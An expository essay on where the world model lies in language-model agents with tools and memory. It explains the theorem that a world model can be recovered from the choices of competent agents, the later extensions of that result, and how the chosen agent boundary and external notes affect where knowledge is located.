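# Where the World Model Is in Language-Model Agents with Tools and Memory

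## What a world model and a scaffolded agent are

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to ordinary software, so that the model's text output can trigger actions such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. Such agents now take on very long tasks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them adversarial) and pays daily fees. Along the way it processes many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

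An agent probably couldn't do well at this without knowing something about what its actions lead to, such as what happens to sales when the price goes up. That kind of knowledge is a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent enough at goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can compute this model from the agent's choices alone. The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer sequences of sub-goals.

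The theorem applies to the agent as a whole, which in the vending test consists of a neural network, the software that calls it, and any files the agent keeps. The theorem doesn't identify where in the agent the world model is, so an agent's success at long tasks doesn't show that its language model has one. The location matters because anyone with access to a notes file can read, correct or delete the knowledge in it, and the file remains when the developer replaces the network. None of this is easy when the knowledge is in the trained network.

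### One task, followed through

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The *network* is the trained language model without the software around it. Its *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input text into output. The *context* is the text the network is processing at a given moment, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. The *scaffold* (called the harness in many sources) is the software that calls the network repeatedly, runs its tool calls and manages its notes. A *tool* is any program the network can call through the scaffold, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a simulator.

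In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", which is the file that introduces a software project. Before calling the network, the scaffold assembles a context containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request.

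The network's first output has two parts, some reasoning and a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The network cannot run commands itself, so the scaffold runs this one, appends both the request and the printed file to the context, and calls the network again on the longer text. The old context is an exact prefix of the new one. The loop repeats, with more reading and editing as needed, until the network produces a message for the user instead of a tool request. In this example, the network tells the user that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The user replies that something is missing from the diagram, and the scaffold appends that reply to the context and starts the loop again.

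The network retains nothing from one call to the next. Its weights do not change, and as van Duijn and colleagues point out, any information from an earlier call has to come back in through the new input. Codex therefore sends the entire history with every call. (OpenAI's servers reuse some of the earlier computation to save time, but this does not change the information available to the network.) On the second call, the network can fit its diagram to the README only because the README's text is now in the context.

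The length of a context is limited, so when the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. This step is called compaction. Part of the list is encrypted, so a user cannot tell just by reading it what information the agent has kept.

Information that has to outlast the context goes into *external memory*, which consists of files or databases outside the weights that persist between calls and can be read back in. The documentation for the *Memory tool* for Anthropic's Claude models gives an example. A user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The network outputs a request to view its memory folder, and the application lists two files, one on customer service and one on refunds. The network requests the first file, and the application returns its text, which includes a rule to address customers by their first name. The rule is now in the context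 and can shape the reply. The tool also comes with a standing instruction that says the context might be reset at any moment, so unrecorded progress may be lost.

Stored text can reach the context by other routes. *Memorix* (2026), a study of how agents select memories, distinguishes rule files that the scaffold inserts in full before the loop starts, ordinary files that enter only when the agent opens them, and fragments that a similarity search pulls out of a database. A file that never reaches the context has no effect on what the network does.

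Scaffolds differ widely in what they save. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents, found a range from no persistent memory to a database with every message and tool output of a session. Some agents let the network write its own standing instructions, which the scaffold loads into later sessions. The word "memory" sometimes also refers to a temporary record. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) uses it for the running record that a research agent named Ark keeps of its tool calls, which is lost when the program ends.

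| Where | In the README task | After one call of the network | After the conversation ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | General knowledge from training | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Internal activity of the network | The computation behind the request to print the file | Gone | Gone |
| Context | Instructions, request, commands and their output | The scaffold sends it again, with additions | Gone, unless the scaffold saves a log |
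| External memory | Standing instructions, saved notes | Still there | Still there |
| Project files | README.md with its new diagram | Still there | Still there |

The service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* takes the separation further than most. It keeps a full event log outside both the context and the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The network retains nothing either, so the agent depends on the log to continue a long job.

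The *whole system* is the network, scaffold, tools and external memory taken together as one agent. README.md, in the bottom row of the table, is hard to classify under this definition. The agent is working on this file but can also reread it later to find out how the software is built. Whether the file belongs to the agent or to its environment depends on where we draw the agent boundary, the line between the two. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats that boundary as a design choice.

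### Rules of change and records of how things are

"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and adopts a broad definition that takes in knowledge of an environment's structure, its state or its dynamics. The theorem needs something narrower. For Richens and colleagues the environment has a set of states, the agent has a set of actions, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state:

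P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′, if the agent takes action a in state s.

A world model is any approximation P̂ of this function whose error stays within some bound ε, so that |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε for all s, a and s′. Suppose a vending machine has ten cans in it and the action is the day's price. The true probability of ending the day with two cans is 0.5 at a price of two dollars and 0.1 at three dollars. An agent that estimates these probabilities as 0.45 and 0.12 is within ε = 0.05 on both. Having a world model is a matter of degree, since any guess qualifies when ε = 1, so the useful question is how accurate the model is and over which states.

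A *state representation* encodes how things are now, but not the rules by which they change. For example, "ten cans left" describes the current stock but not what a price rise would do to it. Zhu likewise points out that the compressed internal representations neural networks learn do not by themselves specify how the environment evolves.

Real notes often mix the two. When Anthropic had an agent run a shop in its office, the agent had tools for keeping notes because the full history of the business would not have fit in the context window. The notes could hold current balances, which are state, and projected cash flow, which is a prediction based on some model of how the business behaves.

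The same is true of the Pokémon-playing agent described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models. The agent's scaffold keeps a map in the context, showing only the squares the player has seen. For puzzles about pushing boulders, the scaffold calls the network with a special prompt to simulate sequences of moves and find one that works. The map mainly records the current state of the game, so the rules for what happens when the player pushes a boulder have to come from the network or from whatever the prompt adds. But because walls in the game do not move, a map of the walls and the rule that walking into one leaves the player in place together fix part of the transition function, though neither does so alone.

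Much of the research that credits language models with world models is about state representations. Van Duijn and colleagues say a network has a world model in the "weak sense" when a researcher can decode the state of the world from the network's internal activity. Their strong sense also requires that the model be coherent, that the network use it, and that it help the network generalize to new situations. A network that meets only the weak sense does not yet have a world model under the transition-function definition.

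### Recoverable, stored, used

Suppose everyone agrees on the transition function. The phrase "has a world model" can still mean three different things.

An agent can have a world model in the sense that an observer could recover the model from the agent's behaviour. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its next action from its history and its goal, and the theorem is about what can be recovered from a policy. It uses two numbers to measure competence. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The *failure rate* δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. For example, if the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time. Both numbers describe only what the agent does.

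It can also mean that some component stores the model, such as the weights, the context, a notes file, or a simulator the agent has written. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent can keep an explicit map or simulation program and consult it when needed, in which case the world model belongs to the system and people can inspect it.

Or it can mean that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. The natural test is to change the stored information and see whether the actions change to match.

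A policy can encode a world model even if the agent never uses one to make predictions. For example, an agent could choose every action by looking it up in an enormous table that lists the best next action for every history and goal. Its policy would be optimal, so an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it. But no entry in the table is a transition probability, and the agent never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it in any specific way, such as for planning.

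An agent can store information without using it, for example in an accurate notes file that it never opens. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode information from a network that does not affect the network's output. An agent can also store a good model that its behaviour does not reveal. Richens and colleagues concede that their method can miss such a model, because an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may not be as competent as the theorem requires.

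People who say that a language model has a world model usually mean that it stores one, and often that it uses it too. The theorem shows only that a world model can be recovered from the whole system.

### A model and the ability to build one

A model of one environment is different from the general ability to build such models. This distinction probably causes more confusion than the others.

In Zhu's formal account, each environment e has its own transition probabilities, and the agent usually does not know which e it is in. Its prediction of the next observation, given a history h and an action a, is an average over the environments that are still possible given h. With an empty history, an agent running a vending machine can use only what is true of vending machines in general, such as that higher prices tend to mean fewer sales. After sixty days of records, far fewer environments are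 possible, and the agent may be able to predict that *this* machine sells four cans a day at three dollars. The weights are the same as on the first day, and only the history, which is stored in the context or in external memory, has changed.

The system's model of this particular machine depends on both the records and the network. Deleting the records removes the specific prediction but leaves the ability to work it out again. If the network is instead replaced with a much weaker one, the sales figures are all still there, but perhaps nothing in the system can turn them into a prediction.

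A network trained on years of logs from the one machine could instead hold the model of that machine in its weights. Something similar may be true of any environment that people have written about at length, such as a famous video game. For an environment that did not exist when training ended, the weights can supply only general knowledge and the ability to learn, and the particulars have to come from the context. This is why unfamiliar games make good test cases.

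### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on where the world model is. The proof concerns what an observer can recover from a competent agent's behaviour, whatever the agent consists of. In swap experiments, researchers put different networks into the same scaffold, or the same network into different scaffolds, and measure how much performance changes. In an *ablation*, they remove or replace one component, such as the notes file, while keeping the weights fixed, to measure how much the system depends on that component. They also test the network on its own, either by questioning it without tools or memory or by training a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a fact from the network's internal activity.

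In their October 2026 survey, van Duijn and colleagues found a growing body of work that looks for world models inside bare networks, mostly in narrow domains such as board games. They list only a few behavioural studies of agents working with their tools and memory, and no studies that examine the network's internal activity while the agent is acting.

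## What the theorem proves and what it is about

Besides their theorem about multi-step goals, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has only immediate goals, its policy determines nothing about the transition probabilities of its environment, even when the agent is perfect. (The conference proceedings list the paper under another title, *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025).) The proof for multi-step goals is a procedure that an observer could in principle carry out on an agent, and going through it is probably the easiest way to see what the theorem is about.

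### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The agent sees the full state at every step. Its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. These are strong simplifications, since a real vending business can go bankrupt for good and its operator can't see how thirsty the customers are.

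The simplest goal is a set of desired states or actions together with a time, which can be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting sub-goals in a fixed order, and by joining several such sequences with "or", so that achieving any one of them is enough. In their example, a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine. It can attempt the repair itself, which takes a series of actions that must all have the intended result, or it can find an engineer. Finding an engineer is the better plan if the repair is difficult, but attempting the repair may be better if engineers are scarce. The better plan depends on the transition probabilities, so the robot's choice carries information about them.

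When a goal joins several sequences, its depth n is the length of the longest one. An agent with failure rate δ satisfies, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

Theorem 1 applies to any such agent with n greater than 1. Writing P for the true probability P(s′ | s, a) of some transition, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

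|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the guaranteed error shrinks faster than this formula suggests, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that pressing a button starts a machine with probability 0.7, and that an observer who doesn't know this number wants to get it from the agent. The observer can't just ask, since the theorem assumes nothing about the agent's ability to report what it knows. Instead the observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

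- take action *a* first, then try the machine 20 times and have it start at most k times;
- take action *b* first, then try the machine 20 times and have it start more than k times.

The first action commits the agent to one of the two alternatives. After that, the agent has no influence over how often the machine starts. It only has to keep returning to the machine and pressing the button, which it can always eventually do because every state is reachable from every other. The best chance of achieving each alternative is therefore a binomial probability, and the better first action depends only on k and the number the observer is looking for.

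Let X be the number of starts in 20 tries. For k = 13, the chance of at most 13 starts is about 0.39, so an optimal agent takes action *b* and bets on more than 13. For k = 14, the chance of at most 14 starts is about 0.58, so it takes action *a*. An observer who tries every value of k therefore sees the agent switch from *b* to *a* at 14, the median of X. Dividing by the number of tries gives an estimate of 14/20 = 0.70. Getting exactly 0.70 is partly luck, because dividing a whole number by 20 can only give a multiple of 0.05. The algorithm in Richens and colleagues' paper subtracts a half before dividing, which gives 0.675.

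Each try adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button in the right state and one for the outcome, and the initial action adds one more. Twenty tries therefore make a goal of depth 41, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.10 for an optimal agent. With 200 tries, or depth 401, the bound falls to about 0.03.

If the agent isn't optimal, its first action shows only that the alternative it chose is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the other one. The agent can choose the worse alternative without losing much only near the median, where the two are about equally likely to succeed. For the machine, this works out as follows.

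| Failure rate δ | k at which the agent can switch | Estimate from 20 tries | Error bound at depth 41 | Error bound at depth 401 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 13 to 15 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 17 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Here, even an agent with only half the best possible chance of success gives the probability to within 0.05. The general bound is looser because it has to hold for every probability and every number of tries.

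The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only the goals in the procedure, roughly one for each value of k.

The recovered model can miss rare events. If pressing the button jams the machine one time in a hundred, the probability of no jams in 20 tries is 0.82. An optimal agent therefore bets on no jams, and the observer estimates the probability of a jam as zero. The absolute error is only 0.01, but the model omits a fault that the machine's owner would want to know about. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited depth or sometimes fail need only learn the more common transitions.

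### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

Theorem 2 is about agents whose goals all concern the next state. Suppose there are two buttons and the goal is for the machine to be running at the next step. The agent's choice shows which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. If both buttons are equally likely to work, an agent that always presses the left one is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

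The proof generalizes this. Any table of choices that are optimal for immediate goals would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effects, and in that environment any given transition can have any probability between 0 and 1. So the observer can't narrow the probability down at all.

The goals in the recovery procedure let the observer quantify the machine's behaviour because they compare it with a count, k out of 20. Immediate goals only compare one action with another.

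### How much competence the theorem needs

The bound in Theorem 1 is finite for any failure rate below 1, and it goes to zero as n grows. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent that achieves very long goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it fails at most of them. This is correct, but few agents may be able to keep their failure rate below a fixed level as goals get longer. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some depth at which the agent does worse than that rate allows. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. An agent with 99% of the best chance at each of 500 independent steps has less than 1% of the best chance at all 500. The proof covers deterministic agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal, so it doesn't strictly apply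 to an agent that consults its history. Still, I wouldn't take Theorem 1 to mean that imperfect agents must have models of unlimited accuracy. It gives a definite accuracy for a given depth and failure rate, if the agent stays within that rate at that depth.

Lu and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the agent to be competent everywhere. They test it on goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition, and certify only that transition. Their error bound has one part that shrinks as 1/n and another that doesn't shrink with depth and is proportional to δ when δ is small. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's behaviour against an environment that is already known.

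Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the competence assumption fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They recovered the transition function with a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the machine example, the agent would choose between 20 starts in a row and k failures in a row. It would prefer the 20 starts once k reached 6, because 0.7²⁰ is slightly larger than 0.3⁶, and the resulting estimate is about 0.71.

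Every agent failed completely at some goals (δ = 1), so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200 or more. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Deeper goals let the observer recover the agent's model more precisely, but they can't improve a poor model.

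Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it, then hid that model from the recovery procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can work from choices alone, even with some very bad failures. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain the result with a later theorem. It replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the goals in the procedure, and shows that a low average is enough to recover the transition function with a low average error. However many tries the goals involve, the error bound includes a term at least as large as the average failure rate, so the model of an agent that fails a little on average may stay slightly wrong.

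### Random choices and hidden states

Language-model agents usually pick their words partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state of their environment. Theorem 1 covers neither case, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

For random policies, the observer looks at which first action the agent takes more often. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer learns nothing from its choices. For failure rates below one half, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but with larger constants.

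Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out in full, the two alternatives for a single value of k list every possible sequence of 20 starts and failures, about a million in all. He shows that goals with two sequences, similar to those in the experiment, are enough. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error from these goals shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

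The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random for long enough will reach the machine and press the button 20 times. Acting at random is therefore an optimal way to pursue either alternative. Only the first decision matters, and to get it right for every k, the agent's policy still has to reflect the true probability.

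Cifuentes acknowledges that the goals refer to the real states, which the agent can't see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, the result could fail. For example, if every state looked the same to the agent, the transition probabilities wouldn't affect what it observed, so an optimal agent wouldn't need to know them.

Nayebi gets a weaker result because the goals are about observations. Two environments with different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so a low failure rate doesn't in general reveal the hidden transition function. But to achieve a low failure rate, the agent must distinguish between histories that call for different confident predictions about what it will observe. To recover the probabilities of those observations, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on an observation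 and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. The two papers don't conflict, because success in Nayebi's setting depends on what the agent can see, while in the other paper it depends on the hidden state. For a vending agent, "earn a profit" is a goal about the real business, while "have the balance on the screen go up" is a goal about observations.

The agent may also not know which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. For example, two vending machines, one in a school and one in an office, may look the same today but need different prices. Under certain conditions, including that the wrong price reduces profit enough, an agent that does nearly as well as possible with both machines must have information in its memory that distinguishes them. "Memory" here means any summary of the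 history that the policy acts on. In a language-model agent, this could be the context or a notes file, and the proof doesn't determine which.

### The policy is the only input

The observer in the recovery procedure supplies goals and looks at the agent's first actions, without inspecting its internals. The procedure therefore works the same way on a neural network, a lookup table or a network with external memory, even when the weights are private.

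But the observer does need to try many goals from the same starting point. Yamin and colleagues describe the agent in this kind of theorem as a mapping from tasks to policies, which the observer queries with different tasks. The estimate of 0.70 came from comparing the agent's responses to a series of goals, so it needn't appear anywhere in the agent while the agent pursues any one of them.

The procedure is also meant to recover the environment's true dynamics, and it recovers the agent's beliefs about them only indirectly. Suppose an agent plans perfectly but treats the machine as if it started half the time. It switches at k = 10, so the observer gets an estimate of 0.50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent isn't competent. At k = 10 it bets on an outcome with a probability of about 0.05 when the alternative has a probability of 0.95. Richens and colleagues note that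 if we instead assume the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if it is wrong. An observer who doesn't know how competent the agent is can't tell from the estimate alone whether 0.50 is the machine's true probability of starting or the agent's mistake.

The theorem does not establish where the world model is or that the agent uses it in any particular way. Richens and colleagues go further in the paper's conclusion, writing that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model because the policy is a function of those activations. This follows if the agent is only a neural network. If its actions also depend on a notes file or a simulator's output, then its policy is a function of those too, and the argument shows only that they and the activations together encode the model.

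### Older claims that regulators are models

The idea that success requires a model is much older than this theorem. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper's proof shows less than its title claims, though people often cite the title as an established result. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues object that it really shows that a regulator's policy is deterministic, and that such a policy could take the same action in every state, which would be odd to call a model.

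Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which does cover every good regulator, at least in deterministic settings. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Then there must be a set of acceptable combinations of thermostat state and room state that the system never leaves once it is inside. For each thermostat state, an observer can list the room states paired with it in the set and treat that list as what the thermostat "believes" about the room. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the thermostat acts and receives new readings, as a person's would if they ruled out impossible room states and perhaps forgot a few details.

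The beliefs can be trivial, however. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the positions where it will stay open. The doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept the example and conclude that such an interpretation isn't necessarily worth taking seriously. On their account, a model depends partly on the observer, who could have chosen another one.

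Theorem 1 leaves the observer much less freedom because the agent is given many goals. Two observers who agree on the states and actions, and who give the same agent the same goals, will both get 0.70 for the machine. A thermostat or a doorstop has one job, and its behaviour in that job fits many interpretations. A general agent has to change its choices as its goals change, and each change rules out some possible environments.

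Even so, the observer has to decide what to count as the agent before querying it. Virgo and colleagues list this among the observer's choices. Richens and colleagues start from an agent and an environment that are already separate, but there is more than one way to separate them when a network has tools and files.

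## Which parts count as the agent, and how a model can be divided among them

The actions of a language-model agent depend on its weights W, its scaffold code C, the contents of its external memory M and its tools T. However many times the scaffold calls the network along the way, the result is an action that affects the environment, such as pressing a button. Seen from outside, the whole loop is one function of the history h and the goal g:

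action = π(h, g; W, C, M, T).

Theorem 1 applies to π as long as the four components stay the same. For π to be deterministic, the network must generate text without randomness, and each tool must always return the same result for the same request. The theorem doesn't otherwise depend on how the work is divided among the components.

### Three systems with the same behaviour

In the earlier example, a machine starts with probability 0.7, and the goals make an agent bet on how many times it will start in 20 tries. The agent bets on "at most k starts" by taking action *a* first, or on "more than k starts" by taking action *b* first. Suppose three developers each build a system for these goals.

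- **Weights system.** Training on the machine's logs has left the number 0.7 in the weights in some form. The network has no files or tools. It works out which bet is better and takes the corresponding action.
- **Notes system.** The network's training data had nothing about this machine, but a notes file contains the line "starts 70% of the time". The network requests the file, and then does the same calculation.
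- **Simulator system.** The number is in neither the weights nor the notes. One of the tools is a program that imitates the machine, with 0.7 in its code. The network requests 10,000 simulated runs of 20 tries, and picks whichever outcome was more common. The program uses the same list of pseudo-random numbers each time, so its results don't vary.

All three systems choose *b* for every k up to 13 and *a* from 14 upwards, so the recovery procedure gives the same estimate, 0.70, for each. More queries of this kind could not distinguish the systems, because the procedure uses only the policy and their policies are identical.

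The network has a different job in each system, however. In the weights system it has to supply the probability and calculate with it, in the notes system it only has to calculate, and in the simulator system it only has to compare two counts. Zhou and colleagues borrow the psychologist Donald Norman's argument that an external aid often changes the task instead of strengthening the ability. A shopping list, for example, replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognizing it, without improving anyone's memory. So "the world model is in the notes" is an incomplete description even of the notes system, because the file holds the probability but the weights hold the rule for turning it into a bet.

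The systems also respond differently to changes. If someone edits the line in the file to "starts 50% of the time", the notes system switches at k = 10, while the other two still switch at 14. If the machine wears out and starts only half the time, a developer can correct the notes system by editing one line and the simulator system by editing one number in a program. The weights system probably needs more training.

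The scaffold is another possible location. Its code could insert the sentence about 70% into every prompt. It could also contain a short routine that chooses between *a* and *b* without calling the network, and the observer would still get 0.70.

### Moving the boundary

Suppose the agent includes everything except the machine. Opening a file or running the simulator is then a step inside the agent, like the computation in one layer of a neural network, and only steps that affect the machine count as actions. All three systems make the best first choice for every k, so they can all meet the theorem's premise. The theorem then implies that each system, taken as a whole, encodes an accurate model.

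If the agent is the network alone, the file, the simulator and the scaffold become part of the environment, and a request to open the file is an action like any other. This makes no difference to the weights system. But the notes system's first action is now "open the notes file", and the goals require the first action to be *a* or *b*. In their proof, Richens and colleagues note that an agent that begins with any third action achieves such a goal with probability zero. The network therefore has a failure rate of 1 at every value of k, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate.

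This doesn't show that the network lacks a world model, because the theorem doesn't apply to a network that doesn't meet its premise. A network with 0.7 in its weights would fail in the same way if it tended to check its notes first.

The observer could forbid lookups and make the notes system's network commit at once. Suppose that without the file, the network treats the machine as starting half the time and therefore makes the same bad bet at k = 10 as the mistaken planner described earlier. Its failure rate on these goals is about 0.95, and at depth 41 the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.46 of the truth. A network that guessed 0.50 for every machine would also satisfy that guarantee here.

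Random behaviour doesn't help much either. If the network opens its notes first a fraction q of the time, it fails every time it does so, and its failure rate is at least q. Cifuentes's extension to random policies applies only if the failure rate is below one half. The network would therefore have to choose without opening its notes more than half the time, and usually choose well when it did, which it could hardly do unless it already had the number.

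Another option is to change the goals so that only the first *a* or *b* action counts, however many lookups come before it. The network that opens its notes would then succeed. But to find out which action it takes, the observer has to let it read the file, which contains the 0.7. The choice depends on the network and the file together, so the observer is in effect querying the whole system again.

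A wide boundary also has problems. Suppose one of the tools is a live connection to the real machine, and the network can run the machine a thousand times before choosing an action. If we count this tool as part of the agent, then part of the environment is inside the agent, and it is trivially true that the agent contains a model of its environment. Treating lookups as internal steps also assumes that the environment waits while they happen. That holds in a turn-based game, but a real vending machine may sell out while its operator searches the web. And if the search is paid for from the business's account, it changes the state of the business, so we have to treat it as an action whether or not we count the file as part of the agent.

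### Who decides where the boundary is

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. For a robot, this usually includes its own motors and sensors. They add that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, and that different purposes may call for different boundaries. By this rule, a simulator is outside the network because the network can't choose what results it gets. A notes file that the network can rewrite as it likes is harder to place. In any case, we can't use the limit of control to locate knowledge.

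Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent depends on an observer's choices. Abel and Richens worked on both this paper and the theorem. The observer must choose a boundary, the variables used to trace an action's causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person, and for others as a separate object.

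Their other example, which is closer to the present case, is a learning algorithm that uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could draw the agent's boundary around all the layers and the random-number generator, or only around the last few layers, which makes the early layers part of the environment. Abel and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Nan Jiang that important quantities, including the optimal policy, can change with this choice.

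Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame. The argument about lookups relies only on a weaker point than their main claim, that a different boundary gives a different agent, which they call a natural conclusion. Once someone has specified the boundary, the actions and the goals, whether the agent meets the theorem's premise is a matter of fact, not taste.

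van Duijn and colleagues discuss the same issue as a question about the "unit of analysis". Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Language models that had failed to coordinate in this game played reasonably well once a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Someone who reports that "the model" can play Hanabi therefore needs to specify whether this means the network or the network with its scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that studies of machine cognition differ in which of the two they examine.

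### Notes that are there from the start, and notes that change

Many scaffolds load certain notes into the context before the first call. If the line about 70% is among them, the network can take *a* or *b* immediately, and it can meet the theorem's premise even if we count only the network as the agent. The theorem then applies to the network, but only to its behavior when every input contains the correct number.

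Let m be the probability given in the note and p̂(W, m) the estimate that the observer recovers. One network might use the number in the note, so that p̂ = m. Another might use the number stored in its weights, so that p̂ = 0.7 whatever m is. A third might average the two numbers. With a correct note, all three give 0.70. If the observer changes the note to 0.5, they give 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60. The theorem assumes nothing about how the network would behave with a false note, so it can't distinguish between the three networks.

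Memory that changes between tasks causes a related problem. The recovery procedure compares an agent's responses to 21 goals, one for each k from 0 to 20, from the same starting point. Suppose the notes system carries out each goal and records what happened. By the second goal its file has a new line, perhaps "14 starts in 20 tries", so M has changed and the observer is querying a different function. If the system revises its estimate as it goes, the switch the observer finds may not match any estimate the system held.

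This is easy to avoid with software. The observer can restore a saved copy of the files before each query and stop each run after the first action, since the procedure uses nothing after that. The result then describes the system as it was when the observer saved the copy. A copy from the first day, with no records, might give 0.50, and one from the sixtieth day might give 0.70.

We could also say that nothing about the system has changed in those sixty days. If h includes everything that has happened since the first day, and the notes are only a summary of h, a single fixed policy produces all the behaviour. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that a policy that responds to its inputs can count as adapting or as one unchanging function, depending on which changes the observer cares about. But describing the system as a fixed policy doesn't make it competent on its first day, and the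 observer still has to say at which point in the history the queries begin.

### Is there a share that belongs to the weights?

A standard rule of information theory suggests that the question of what fraction of a system's world model is in its weights often has no single answer. Richens and colleagues don't raise this question, and the following analysis, which applies that rule, is not part of their result.

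Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of reliable machines, which start 70% of the time, and unreliable ones, which start 30% of the time. Let X be the type of the machine that the agent operates. Someone who knows nothing else about the machine lacks exactly one bit of information about X. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which knowing the weights would reduce that uncertainty on average, and I(X; M) is the same quantity for the notes. I(X; M | W) is the further reduction that the notes give someone who already knows the weights. The chain rule for mutual information allows us to divide the total in two ways:

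I(X; W, M) = I(X; W) + I(X; M | W) = I(X; M) + I(X; W | M).

The first division counts the weights first and credits the notes with whatever they add. The second counts the notes first.

Suppose the weights and the notes both contain the machine's type, which is one bit of information. The weights' share of that bit is 1 if we count the weights first, because the notes then add nothing, and 0 if we count the notes first.

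Now suppose that the notes are in code, and the weights contain the key, a random bit independent of the machine. If the key is 0, the notes say "reliable" for a reliable machine and "unreliable" for an unreliable one. If the key is 1, the two words are swapped. To someone who has only the notes or only the key, both types are still equally likely. Someone who has both knows the type for certain.

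| Information about the machine's type, in bits | Fact stored in both places | Notes in code, key in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the weights alone | 1 | 0 |
| From the notes alone | 1 | 0 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Credited to the weights if we count them first | 1 | 0 |
| Credited to the weights if we count them second | 0 | 1 |

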